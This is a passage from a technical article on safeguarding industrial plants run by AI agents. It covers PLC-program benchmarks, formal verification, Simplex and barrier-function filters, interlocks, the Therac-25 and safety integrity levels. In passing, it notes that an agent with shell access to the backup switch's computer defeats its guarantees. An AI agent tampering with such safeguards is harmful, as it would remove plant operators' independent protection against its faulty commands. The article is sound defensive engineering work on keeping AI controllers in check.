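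One test used diagrams of plant states joined by permitted transitions. The model had to find a route from a fault back to normal operation and could retry up to five times. On the largest diagrams, with 25 states and 300 transitions, GPT-4o's first route was valid 80% of the time, and retries raised this to 100%. The small model Llama 3.2 improved only from 25% to 30%, because it mostly repeated routes the validator had already rejected. An ordinary path-finding program would solve all the diagrams, so the result is evidence about the loop of validation and retries more than about the need for a language model.

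The tests left out the fallback, the most important part of the design. When the attempts ran out, the route test kept the model's last answer, and the heater experiment applied the best candidate so far. That is harmless on a diagram or a tiny heater, but a plant should not run an action that has failed its check five times just because it came closest to passing.

Retries also take time. With the real heaters, the model took 34 seconds on average to settle on an action, and 73 seconds in one case. The heaters kept running on the previous command while it worked, so the readings drifted from the model's predictions, which led to more retries. The average fell to 12 seconds in simulation, but there the plant paused while the model worked, which a real plant doesn't do. The loop therefore suits recipes and slow recoveries better than anything urgent, and a governor must still check the plant's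 current state before releasing the result.

The prediction should also come from the simulator, not the language model. When a language model calculated the heaters' temperature, its result after 30 seconds was 3.3 degrees too high, although the correct value had risen by only about half a degree in that time.

### PLC programs that look right

PLCWorld, published in October 2026, measures how often a plausible PLC program fails when it has to control a machine. It has 100 tasks, such as positioning a table or handing a part from one device to another. For each task, a model writes a program in Structured Text, a common PLC language. The program then runs against a simulated plant that responds in every cycle, so a gripper takes time to close and a sensor changes only when the part has moved. Varying the starting positions and response times gives 473 cases.

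Kim and colleagues score whether a program completes the task separately from whether it breaks a safety rule. This matters because a program can complete the task but send the machine through a forbidden zone on the way, or fail harmlessly by never starting.

Six models each wrote three programs per task, which makes 1,419 cases per model. Before the simulation, a static check read each program to see whether it had the required structure and used the inputs and outputs correctly. These are the results of four of the models for the cases that passed:

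| Model | Cases past the check | Task done safely | Task done, safety rule broken | Task failed, no rule broken | Task failed, safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1,393 | 873 | 16 | 289 | 215 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,170 | 811 | 57 | 185 | 117 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,028 | 687 | 71 | 124 | 146 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1,299 | 656 | 42 | 302 | 299 |

For GPT-5.5, 520 of the 1,393 cases (37%) ended in a failed task, a broken safety rule or both. Gemini 3.8 Flash did better at 31%, but fewer of its programs passed the check.

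Performance on the hard cases was much worse than the averages suggest. GPT-5.5 completed about 84% of both the easy and the medium cases, but only 25% of the hard ones, in which independent jobs share equipment, as they routinely do on real production lines. In the hard motion tasks, its programs broke a safety rule in 65% of the runs.

Adding a compiler, which is a stricter check than the one in the table, didn't help much. AutoPLC, one of the four more elaborate workflows that Kim and colleagues tested, sends each program through a commercial compiler and has the model repair any errors. Of the 452 cases whose programs compiled, 179 (40%) still failed or broke a rule. None of the four workflows was consistently better than asking GPT-5.5 once.

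The tasks are solvable, since the benchmark's own reference programs passed all 473 cases. Slow programs aren't the main reason for the failures, because doubling the final deadline raised GPT-5.5's success rate by only 1.3 percentage points. But nobody has compared the simulated plants with measurements from real equipment, and the six models had a single attempt without tools or feedback. In practice, an engineer would let the agent test and correct its program. Newer models would presumably do better too, so the exact rates will soon be out of date. It seems safer to rely on the more general finding that reading or compiling a program is a poor way to predict what the machine will do.

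### Proving a property for every input

Formal verification can cover the branches that a simulated run misses. An engineer writes a property that must always hold, for example that the motor output is never on while the guard input is open. A program called a model checker then works out which combinations of values the PLC program could reach, for any sequence of inputs. It either proves the property or returns a sequence of inputs that breaks it.

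Testing every combination of inputs soon becomes impractical. Twenty on-off inputs have 1,048,576 combinations in a single cycle and about a trillion over two cycles. A model checker handles this by analyzing large groups of states at once, although it can run out of time. Some checkers also cover only a fixed number of cycles, so a six-cycle check misses a fault that first appears in the seventh.

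CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, developed a tool of this kind, PLCverif, to go beyond the testing it had long relied on (Lopez-Miguel, Tournier and Fernandez, 2022, *PLCverif*). It started using the tool internally in 2019 and released it publicly in 2020. According to *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which presents a successor, PLCverif found safety violations that manual review had missed in an accelerator's interlock system.

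CERN verified a complete safety program for GSI, a German accelerator laboratory. The program keeps people out of areas exposed to the beam, and it has too many possible configurations to test them all. *Formal Verification of PLCs as a Service* (Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, 2025) describes how one team wrote the requirements, another wrote the program and a third did the proofs.

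The most common problem in CERN's projects was incomplete requirements, ahead of bugs in the code. A typical pair of requirements specifies that one signal switches an output on and another switches it off, but not what happens when both arrive together. In a PLC program, the last line that sets the output then determines its state. A language model given such requirements will also produce one behavior or the other without anyone having chosen it.

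A faulty program can pass a proof if the property being proved contains the same error, as happened with one program in PLCWorld. The task was to release a part onto a receiver, where a sensor confirms that the part has arrived. The model misread the sensor's signal as meaning that the receiver was ready. Its program waited for the signal before opening the gripper, so the gripper never opened. The workflow, Agents4PLC, had also used the model to write the properties, which contained the same misreading, so the program passed. The proof included no model of the plant, so it allowed the sensor to switch on at any time, which a real sensor wouldn't do before the part arrived.

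Even so, the programs that passed this workflow's proofs succeeded in 37 of 40 cases and broke no safety rule, though they covered only 11 of the 100 tasks. All three failures came from the program with the misread sensor. The checker ran out of time on 69 other tasks, and the programs for those tasks broke a safety rule in 85 of 354 cases. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the proofs, since simple programs are both easier to prove and easier to get right.

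A plant needs both kinds of check for a PLC program that an agent has written. Someone other than the agent should write the safety properties, and a model checker should try to prove them. If the checker runs out of time, the program has not passed. The program should then run against a simulated machine over the whole range of response times. For the gripper, that means closing times of 0.10 and 0.20 seconds as well as 0.15. The engineering software should then install exactly the version that passed. The trapped-ion system's tokens are a good example of how to do this.

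Verification is also harder because suppliers often hide the code of their ready-made functions. For GSI, the verifiers had to write their own versions based on the manual and simulations, and one version took about 100 lines of code. The proof holds only to the extent that these versions match the originals. It also covers only what happens up to the PLC's outputs, so it can show that a program switches off a motor whenever somebody interrupts the light curtain, but not that the machine then stops in time.

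## Limiting commands to moving machines and continuous processes

Whether a machine stops in time depends on how fast it is moving when the stop begins, how hard it can brake and how long the brake takes to respond. A governor that compares the requested speed with a fixed range ignores these factors. One meter per second may be harmless in the middle of an axis's travel but wreck the machine near the end.

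*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and traveling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so it satisfies every rule about its position, but no command can prevent the crash. Hot equipment can get into the same situation. If a furnace is 5 degrees below its limit and its heating elements hold enough heat to raise it by 8, it will exceed the limit even if the power is switched off. Before a governor for such machines passes a command, it has to work out whether the machine could still stop safely afterwards.

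### States that are safe now but beyond saving

A state here is everything about the machine that determines what it can do next, such as an axis's position and speed. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state in which the machine is currently within its limits. The safe set is smaller and contains only states from which the controller can keep the machine within its limits indefinitely. The viability kernel is the largest safe set that the machine's brakes and motors allow. The car at the wall is in the constraint set but outside the kernel.

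For a single axis, the kernel takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the axis is moving toward its end stop at speed *v*, it can brake at 2 m/s², and 0.1 seconds pass before the brake takes hold. The axis covers 0.1*v* during the delay and *v*²/(2 × 2) while braking. It can stop within a remaining distance *d* only if

0.1*v* + *v*²/4 ≤ *d*

With 0.25 meters left, the highest safe speed is about 0.82 m/s. Without the delay, it would be 1.0 m/s. If an agent requests 1.0 m/s, the governor should cut it to 0.82 m/s. At 1.0 m/s, the axis would need 0.35 meters to stop and would hit the end stop at about 0.63 m/s.

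| Distance left | Highest safe speed, no delay | With 0.1 s delay | With 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 m | 2.00 m/s | 1.81 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| 0.50 m | 1.41 m/s | 1.23 m/s | 0.45 m/s |
| 0.25 m | 1.00 m/s | 0.82 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0.63 m/s | 0.46 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

The last column is roughly what would apply if a language model had to detect the danger and trigger the stop itself, which would require the axis to move very slowly.

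The table also shows why the speed has to be checked repeatedly. A speed of 0.8 m/s is acceptable with 0.25 meters left but far too fast with 0.10 meters left, and the axis covers the distance between those points in about a fifth of a second. The rule checks on single commands described earlier run once, when the command arrives. This calculation has to run in every cycle while the axis moves, so it belongs in the PLC or the motor's drive. The time between cycles also counts as delay, so checking every 10 milliseconds lowers the limit at 0.25 meters from 0.82 to 0.80 m/s.

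### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture uses the safe set to decide which of two controllers runs the machine. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in the 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008) summarizes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

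In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove it for a fast one. They run the fast one first and let it rearrange items but not add, change or delete any. A short check then tests whether the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow one sorts the list. The output is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person sorted the list in its place.

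A machine is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a command is correct. Sha's answer is that nobody needs to. It is enough to know whether the simple controller could still rescue the machine after the command. In the form that Hobbs and colleagues give, a Simplex filter does the following in each cycle:

1. It predicts the state the machine would reach under the requested command.
2. It checks whether that state is in the safe set of the backup controller.
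3. If it is, the filter passes the command. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's command.

For the axis, the backup controller brakes as hard as it can. For machines with no simple formula, the filter can simulate the backup maneuver from the predicted state and check whether it stays within the limits. This needs less mathematics in advance, but the simulation becomes less accurate as the maneuver gets longer. If the software that plans the stop fails to find a new path in one cycle, the machine can follow the last path that passed the check, so nobody has to prove that the planner always succeeds.

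These steps don't depend on whether the requesting controller is a language model, another kind of neural network or a human operator. A plant can therefore replace the model without verifying the filter again, which matters when vendors release new models every few months. Sha lists three things that engineers do have to verify: faults in the complex component can't corrupt the simple one, the simple component always runs on time, and the simple component works despite every fault the design assumes. If an agent has a shell on the computer that runs the switch, the first condition isn't met, even if the switch itself is well designed.

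Relying on a backup controller restricts the machine to conditions in which the backup can keep it safe. In Sha's example, the Boeing 777 has a sophisticated controller for normal flight and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle. A crude backup narrows that range. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) widens it for mobile robots by switching among several verified backup controllers. They report that the robot stayed safe when they injected faults, and when the main controller had learned by imitating examples.

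Engineers also have to design the switching rule for each use case, as noted in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), which applies Simplex to deep-learning systems.

### What aviation has learned

Some evidence for this approach comes from a system in which the untrusted controller is a human. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. Auto GCAS, a ground collision avoidance system installed less than two years earlier, then rolled the wings level and pulled up. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

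Auto GCAS continually predicts the path of that one recovery maneuver and starts it when the path comes too close to the terrain. Its designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and their third was to prevent collisions. They chose this order because pilots can switch the system off, and one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. The designers therefore had test pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to set the system to act within the last 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to recover. Operators will likewise switch off an axis governor that brakes for no visible reason, so its margins should be tested with them in a similar way.

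Engineers call these methods runtime assurance. Aviation has a standard for it, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021). The standard allows checks during operation as an alternative to proving in advance that a complex function is safe. It divides the safeguard into an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function, each of which must meet the level of assurance that the aircraft's safety assessment requires. One of its worked examples is an autopilot based on machine learning.

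The 2021 version also lets developers upgrade the complex function after certification with as little re-approval as possible. A plant owner would want to be able to upgrade a language model the same way. However, the standard was written with unmanned aircraft in mind, and it doesn't cover integrating hardware and software. It is a good template for a machine's governor, but following it doesn't prove that the machine complies with machinery rules.

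### Moving a setpoint part of the way

A reference governor suits agents that change setpoints and leave the rest to an ordinary control loop. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026) describes it as a device that manages limits by modifying the setpoint given to an already stable loop.

In each time step *t*, the governor has the requested setpoint *r*(*t*) and the one it sent last time, *v*(*t* − 1). It sends

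*v*(*t*) = *v*(*t* − 1) + κ[*r*(*t*) − *v*(*t* − 1)]

and chooses the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which the pair (*x*(*t*), *v*(*t*)) lies in the maximal admissible set. Here *x*(*t*) is the machine's current state. *Preview Reference Governors* (2021) defines the set as all combinations of a starting state and a constant setpoint that satisfy the limits at every future step. With κ = 1 the request goes through unchanged, and with κ = 0 the governor keeps the old setpoint, as *A Reference Governor for Overshoot Mitigation of Tracking Control Systems* (2020) explains.

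For example, suppose a furnace is steady at 180 °C, its limit is 195 °C, and its control loop overshoots each change by 20%. If an agent requests 194 °C, a range check passes the request, but the 14-degree step would peak at 180 + 1.2 × 14 = 196.8 °C. The largest safe step is 15 ÷ 1.2 = 12.5 degrees, so the governor sends 192.5 °C, which means κ = 12.5 ÷ 14, or about 0.89. Once the furnace has settled there, the remaining 1.5-degree step would peak at only 194.3 °C, so the governor sends the requested 194 °C.

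To do this in general, the governor needs a model of how the loop responds to a setpoint. For linear systems, where doubling the input doubles the response, a finite list of inequalities defines the admissible set if the designer keeps the final resting value slightly inside the limit. Modest hardware can then check these inequalities fast enough.

Keeping the old setpoint is a safe fallback because the governor accepted it on the basis that the machine could hold it forever. The fallback stops being safe if something outside the model changes, such as cooling water flow.

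On a machine with several inputs, the basic version uses one κ for all of them, so a furnace zone near its limit would slow the changes in every other zone too. *Decoupled Reference Governors* (2020) points out this weakness and develops an alternative.

### Changing a command as little as possible

A control barrier function works on the command itself. Aaron Ames and colleagues used it for adaptive cruise control in 2014 and set out the method more fully in 2017. In each cycle, the filter solves a small optimization problem:

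minimize ‖*u* − *u*ᵣ‖² subject to d*h*/d*t* + α*h* ≥ 0

The symbols have these meanings:

- *u* is the command the filter will send, chosen from those the machine can carry out.
- *u*ᵣ is the command that the agent or learned controller requested.
- ‖*u* − *u*ᵣ‖² is the squared size of the difference between them.
- *h* is a safety margin calculated from the machine's state. It is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside.
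- d*h*/d*t* is how fast the margin would change under the command *u*.
- α is a positive number that sets how fast the margin may shrink.

The condition lets the margin shrink quickly when it is large but not at all when *h* = 0, so the machine can't cross the edge. From the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the request. If the request already meets the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged.

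For the axis, leaving out the delay for simplicity, a suitable margin is *h* = 4*d* − *v*². It is positive exactly when the axis can stop in the distance it has. The command *u* is the acceleration, from −2 to +2 m/s². The distance shrinks at the rate *v*, so d*h*/d*t* = −4*v* − 2*vu*. With *d* = 0.25 meters and α = 5 per second, the filter gives these results:

| Speed | Margin *h* | Highest acceleration allowed |
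|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.75 | +1.75 m/s² |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.36 | −0.875 m/s² |
| 1.0 m/s | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

At 0.5 m/s, a request to accelerate at 1 m/s² passes through the filter unchanged. At 0.8 m/s, the axis must start braking, but not yet at full force. A smaller α would make the filter intervene earlier.

Choosing *h* is the hard part. When the command *u* is an acceleration, the margin has to include the speed *v* as well as the distance *d*. If *h* were the distance alone, the condition would contain no *u* for the filter to adjust, because the distance shrinks at the rate *v* whatever the acceleration is at that instant. For a robot arm with six joints, finding an *h* that always leaves a permitted command can be a research project.

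Hobbs and colleagues compared the designs on a simulated object heading for a wall. The Simplex filters switched abruptly between full acceleration and full braking, whereas the barrier filters slowed the object gradually and kept it slightly farther from the safety limit. Rapid switching, or chatter, can wear out actuators. But Jäger and colleagues attribute chatter to optimization-based filters, so an engineer shouldn't assume that either design is free of it and should check the motor current during a trial.

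### Wrong models, failed sensors and no way out

| Design | What it must know | What it does with an unsafe request | If no safe command exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | A backup controller and the states it can save | Replaces it with the backup's command | The backup runs anyway and may fail |
| Reference governor | How the control loop responds to a constant setpoint | Moves the setpoint only part of the way | It can only hold the old setpoint |
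| Control barrier function | How each command changes the margin, and what the actuators can do | Makes the smallest sufficient change | The optimization has no solution, so a backup must take over |

All three guarantees hold for the real machine only to the extent that it matches the model. If the axis carries a heavier part than usual and brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead of 2, it needs about 0.31 meters to stop from the permitted 0.82 m/s and overruns by 6 centimeters. If the engineer had entered 1.5 from the start, the limit would have been 0.73 m/s. Reducing the speed by only about a tenth would therefore cover the heavy part, provided somebody has measured the braking with it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a more systematic version, in which the model includes a range of disturbances and the filter has to keep the machine safe under all of them.

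The model can be learned from the machine's records. *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* describes an earlier method, published by Ossareh in 2023, that builds the admissible set from such records. The method assumes the records are free of noise, but plant records always contain some, so later work has to allow for the resulting error.

A failed sensor is worse than a slightly wrong model. If the position sensor freezes, the axis appears to be standing still with 0.25 meters to go, and the filter will accept almost any command. For most axes, the governor should brake to a stop as soon as the reading becomes implausible, for example when the motor draws current but the position doesn't change. Braking doesn't require a position measurement, and standing still is usually safe. A process that needs cooling or stirring has to go to its own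 safe state instead. Auto GCAS, by contrast, doesn't act when a supporting system has failed, because a pull-up based on a wrong attitude reading could fly the aircraft into the ground.

Even with perfect information, two limits can conflict. If a second carriage is following the axis closely, braking hard enough to avoid the end stop may cause a collision from behind. A filter with a condition for each danger then finds no command that meets both. Designers can prevent this conflict earlier by including the second carriage in the definition of the safe set. The certified stop function remains as a backup for cases the definition omits.

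### Filters under learned robot policies

Most tests of these filters with generative models involve vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, added a barrier filter called AEGIS to one such model, π0.5. They built 32 simulated tabletop scenarios with an obstacle near the target or in the arm's path, and ran 1,600 episodes.

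AEGIS first shows a separate vision-language model the scene and the instruction, and has it name the one object most likely to be in the way. An object detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras locate it in space. The software wraps the object and the robot's gripper in ellipsoids and bases the margin *h* on the distance between them. The filter then adjusts the control model's movement commands 20 times a second.

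| Test | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Arm moves without rotating | 18.7% → 77.9% | 50.9% → 68.1% |
| Arm moves and rotates | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |
| Long tasks only, with rotation | 16.5% → 59.8% | 54.3% → 46.3% |

The first figure in each pair is for the model alone and the second for the model with AEGIS. The filter's calculation took 0.356 milliseconds per step, less than 2% of the cycle, so computing time is not a reason to avoid a filter of this kind. Safety and productivity mostly improved together, because an arm that knocks things over often blocks its own way to the target.

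Collisions still occurred in 22% to 31% of episodes. The paper's proof that the gripper can't hit the obstacle assumes that the ellipsoid encloses the whole obstacle, but the vision-language model sometimes named the wrong object, or the detector put it in the wrong place. The software also discards the 20% of measured points farthest from the object's center to remove stray readings, and this can cut off a real edge. The gripper can then run into something while *h* is still positive. The filter also protected only the gripper, so the elbow could still hit things.

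A factory axis with a position encoder and a fixed end stop avoids nearly all of these problems. The results apply more directly to a robot that picks parts out of a bin, where the obstacle's position must be estimated.

On the long tasks, the filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions that the model had rarely encountered in training, such as unusually high ones, and the model then behaved erratically. The arm was safe but didn't finish the job. Hu and colleagues propose training data that covers such positions, and *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) follows that approach, using more diverse demonstrations. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) and *VLPSA* (2026) extend the protection to more of the arm. AEGIS also ran on a real arm, which avoided obstacles that the unfiltered model hit, but the evidence is a video of two tasks rather than a success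 rate.

Some hazards are hard to express as a formula, such as which positions of an open bag will spill its contents. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter that learns its safety margin from images, for a robot handling such a bag. Without any filter, a test sequence of movements lifted and spilled the bag every time. A filter that switches, much like Simplex, lifted the bag least but also allowed little movement along the table, a loss of usefulness that a gradual filter is meant to avoid. Speed is again a problem, since one version can evaluate thousands of possible actions in 10 milliseconds, but a version that predicts future images with a large model can't evaluate 50 in that time. A learned margin is also only as reliable as its training examples, so it shouldn't replace a calculated one where a calculation is possible.

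### Separate checks for intent, surroundings and motion

Even a perfect braking filter will let an agent move the wrong axis if the motion is gentle. The position paper *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) argues that no single safeguard can cover everything, because the necessary information becomes available at different times. A plan can be checked against the user's request and permissions before anything moves. Checking that the surroundings are fit for the plan requires current sensor readings, and checking that the motion stays safe requires the path, which doesn't exist until the machine is moving.

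In one example, a robot in a care home has to visit three residents and bring water if needed. The first check rejects a plan that enters a room during rest hours. The second blocks one room because a clinical procedure is under way, and lowers the speed limit in a dim corridor. The third stops the robot when somebody steps into its path, and a barrier function limits the force of its arm as it hands over the water. Each check works under a contract in which it assumes that the previous check has worked and guarantees something to the next. When the third check finds that someone has moved the furniture, it reports back so that the planner can revise the plan.

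The core of the argument is sound, because the proof about the light curtain applies to any check that runs before the information needed to decide is available. The stronger claim, that three layers are the minimum, is partly a matter of definition. Bensalem and colleagues count a single component that performs the three checks in order as a three-layer system with hidden boundaries, so no design could refute the claim. There is still a good practical reason to keep the boundaries visible, because engineers can then test each check by itself.

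Existing governors often cover only part of this. ADMITBench's gates check authority, evidence and predicted consequences, but Misra and colleagues state that ADMITBench isn't a real-time switching controller and doesn't inherit the guarantees of one. A plant that uses such gates still needs braking logic in the PLC.

### The combined probability

Bensalem and colleagues also want to combine the three checks into one number, the probability that the whole system behaves safely. If the checks succeed with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, that probability is at least *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ − 2, however their failures are related. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, this lower bound is 0.77. The exact probability is *p*₁ times the probability that the second check succeeds given that the first did, times the probability that the third succeeds given that the first two did. They assume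 0.94 and 0.96 for these two conditional probabilities, which gives 0.857.

The figure of 0.830, which the paper presents as a second, tighter lower bound, is an upper bound. The formula adds back the probability that each pair of checks fails together without subtracting the probability that all three fail, so the result is higher than the exact value of 0.826 that the paper calculates from the same inputs. The paper also gives a second "exact" value for the same system, 0.857, because its assumptions contradict each other. It assumes a probability of 0.94 that the second check succeeds when the first does, but its assumption that any two checks fail together 2% of the time implies 0.916.

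These slips can be corrected, but the inputs are a bigger problem, as Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge. An agent's steps depend on one another, so the usual statistics for independent trials don't apply. The uncertainties also add up. If each of the three probabilities is known to within 0.03, the simple lower bound is known only to within 0.09. Someone has to measure everything again whenever the plant changes the model. Their illustrative values come from tests of other systems on other tasks, and they call the bounds a target for certification, not certificates usable today.

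The formula also treats a system as unsafe if any one check fails. It correctly counts a gentle movement of the wrong axis as unsafe, but it doesn't describe protection layers, which must all fail for an accident to happen. Failures that coincide, for example because two checks use the same language model, raise the combined figure when any one failure is unsafe, but they are the main danger for protection layers.

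A plant can adopt the separation without using the number, and the braking check in particular doesn't need statistics about language models. An engineer can run the axis toward its end stop at the permitted speed with the heaviest part it carries, cut the request, and measure where the axis stops. The result stays valid if the vendor replaces the model, but becomes invalid as the brake wears.

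## Physical interlocks and independent protection layers

A governor that calculates braking distances still depends on the PLC, the drive and the position sensor. If one of them fails, or somebody changes the program, the machine needs protection that works without them. Most machines already have such protection because people also give them wrong commands.

### What the devices do

| Device | What sets it off | What it does |
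|---|---|---|
| Guard switch | Someone opens the door | Cuts power to the drive; some versions also keep the door locked until the motion has stopped |
| Light curtain | A hand or body interrupts a beam | Cuts power to the drive |
| Emergency stop | A person presses the button | Stops the machine until someone releases the button and restarts it |
| Safe torque off, built into the drive | A signal from one of the devices above | Blocks the electrical pulses that the motor needs to produce torque |
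| Relief valve | Pressure overcomes a spring | Lets gas or liquid out |
| Mechanical end stop | The moving part hits it | Absorbs the impact |
| Safety controller | Readings from its own sensors | Brings the machine to its safe state |

Engineers usually wire the electrical devices so that a fault stops the machine. A guard circuit carries current while the door is closed, and the drive can run only while the current flows. Opening the door breaks the circuit, and so does a cut wire or a loose plug. Relay contacts can weld together, so engineers put two relays in series, and either one can cut the power. The circuit checks that both have opened before it allows a restart. Without this check, a welded relay could go unnoticed until the other one failed too.

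The position and size of a protective device matter as much as its wiring. If a hand moves at 2 meters per second and the machine takes 0.3 seconds to stop, a light curtain has to be at least 0.6 meters from the danger, plus a margin. An end stop has to absorb the energy of the moving part, which rises with the square of the speed. A 200-kilogram carriage carries about 40 joules at 0.63 m/s and 400 joules at 2 m/s. The stop has to be sized for the highest speed the drive can reach, even if the governor normally keeps the carriage slower, because it has to work when the governor fails.

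The emergency stop is the weakest device in the table because a person has to notice the danger and reach the button. It is little use against a command that does its damage in half a second. Cutting the torque does not always stop a machine at once, since a heavy roller keeps turning and a vertical axis without a brake falls.

A safety controller is more flexible than a switch or a spring because engineers program it. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, describes safety controllers as generally a type of PLC designed and built to a higher standard. One widely used model runs the same program on three processors, compares their outputs in every cycle and takes a processor out of service if its output differs from the other two. This protects against a random fault in one processor but not against a wrong program, which all three would run.

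### The Therac-25

The best-known case of a manufacturer leaving out hardware interlocks is the Therac-25, a machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs how it gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. The earlier Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits to monitor the beam. In the Therac-25, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) used software for more of this protection and decided not to duplicate all of the hardware.

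In March 1986 a radiation therapy operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made during that time. The screen showed that the beam was ready. When she turned it on, the patient received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180, in less than a second and concentrated on about a centimeter of his back. The machine paused with the message "Malfunction 54." The radiation had saturated its sensors, so it displayed a dose far below the prescription. The operator was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the beam hit him again. He died five months later. The same fault killed a second patient in Tyler that spring.

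The Therac-20 contained the same bug. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers up to three times a week whenever a new class of students used it, because the students edited their entries in unusual ways. The bug injured nobody because the protective circuits kept the beam off. Accident records rarely allow such a close comparison of the same software error with and without hardware interlocks.

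AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors and gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ for the computer selecting the wrong energy, without justifying the figure. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, modified the machines and announced that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, later developed unexplained skin damage, hospital staff ruled out the machine partly because of that claim.

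In 1987 AECL added a hardware circuit to the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine that halts the beam after a single pulse if the radiation is too high, whatever the software is doing. Leveson and Turner conclude that engineers should not remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. In *The Therac-25*, written 30 years later, Leveson notes that software often controls the hardware backups still in use. Before connecting an agent, a plant engineer should therefore trace each interlock from its sensor to the power it cuts. If the path runs through an ordinary PLC program, anyone who can change that program can remove the interlock.

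### What a safety integrity level promises

Several standards set out how reliable a safeguard has to be. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems. IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants such as refineries, and ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. They apply to a complete safety function, such as closing the steam valve when the pressure exceeds 8 bar.

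IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. IEC 61511-1 (IEC, 2003) quantifies each level in two ways: the probability that a function fails when needed, for functions needed about once a year or less, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour, for functions in frequent or constant use.

| Level | Failures when needed | Dangerous failures per hour | About one dangerous failure in |
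|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

ISO 13849 uses performance levels from *a* to *e*, which also depend on dangerous failures per hour. Level *d* roughly matches SIL 2, and level *e* matches SIL 3. IEC tells process plants to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because it is hard to achieve and maintain. It suggests changing the process or adding another protection layer instead.

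A safety function's SIL depends on all its components, so a controller advertised as "SIL 3" does not make the whole function SIL 3. Suppose the pressure sensor fails 3 times in 1,000 demands, the controller 0.2 times and the valve 8 times. Together they fail about 11 times in 1,000, so the function only reaches SIL 1. A better controller would barely lower that rate, so the money is better spent on the valve.

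The chance that a safety function will fail when needed also depends on how often the plant tests it. A valve that has stuck open looks normal until it needs to close. If a safety function fails dangerously once in 50 years on average and the plant tests it every year, a failure goes unnoticed for half a year on average. The chance that the function is broken at a random moment is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Testing every two years instead doubles that chance.

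IEC distinguishes random hardware failures, which engineers can predict statistically, from systematic failures, such as a mistake in the specification or the program, which they can't. A SIL therefore comes with requirements for how people design, review and change the system, and its number is little evidence of whether they chose the right pressure limit. AECL's figure of 10⁻¹¹ also left out systematic failures, but it came without the process requirements.

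The standards are only starting to deal with AI. The third edition of IEC 61508 is expected in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *Standards Development*. A draft published by BSI, the British standards body, says that the new edition, together with the specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, will cover some AI techniques. Using an agent to operate a machine doesn't have to wait for the new edition if the safety functions around the agent contain no AI. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety, lists conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment as one of the three arrangements it covers.

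### Multiplying the layers

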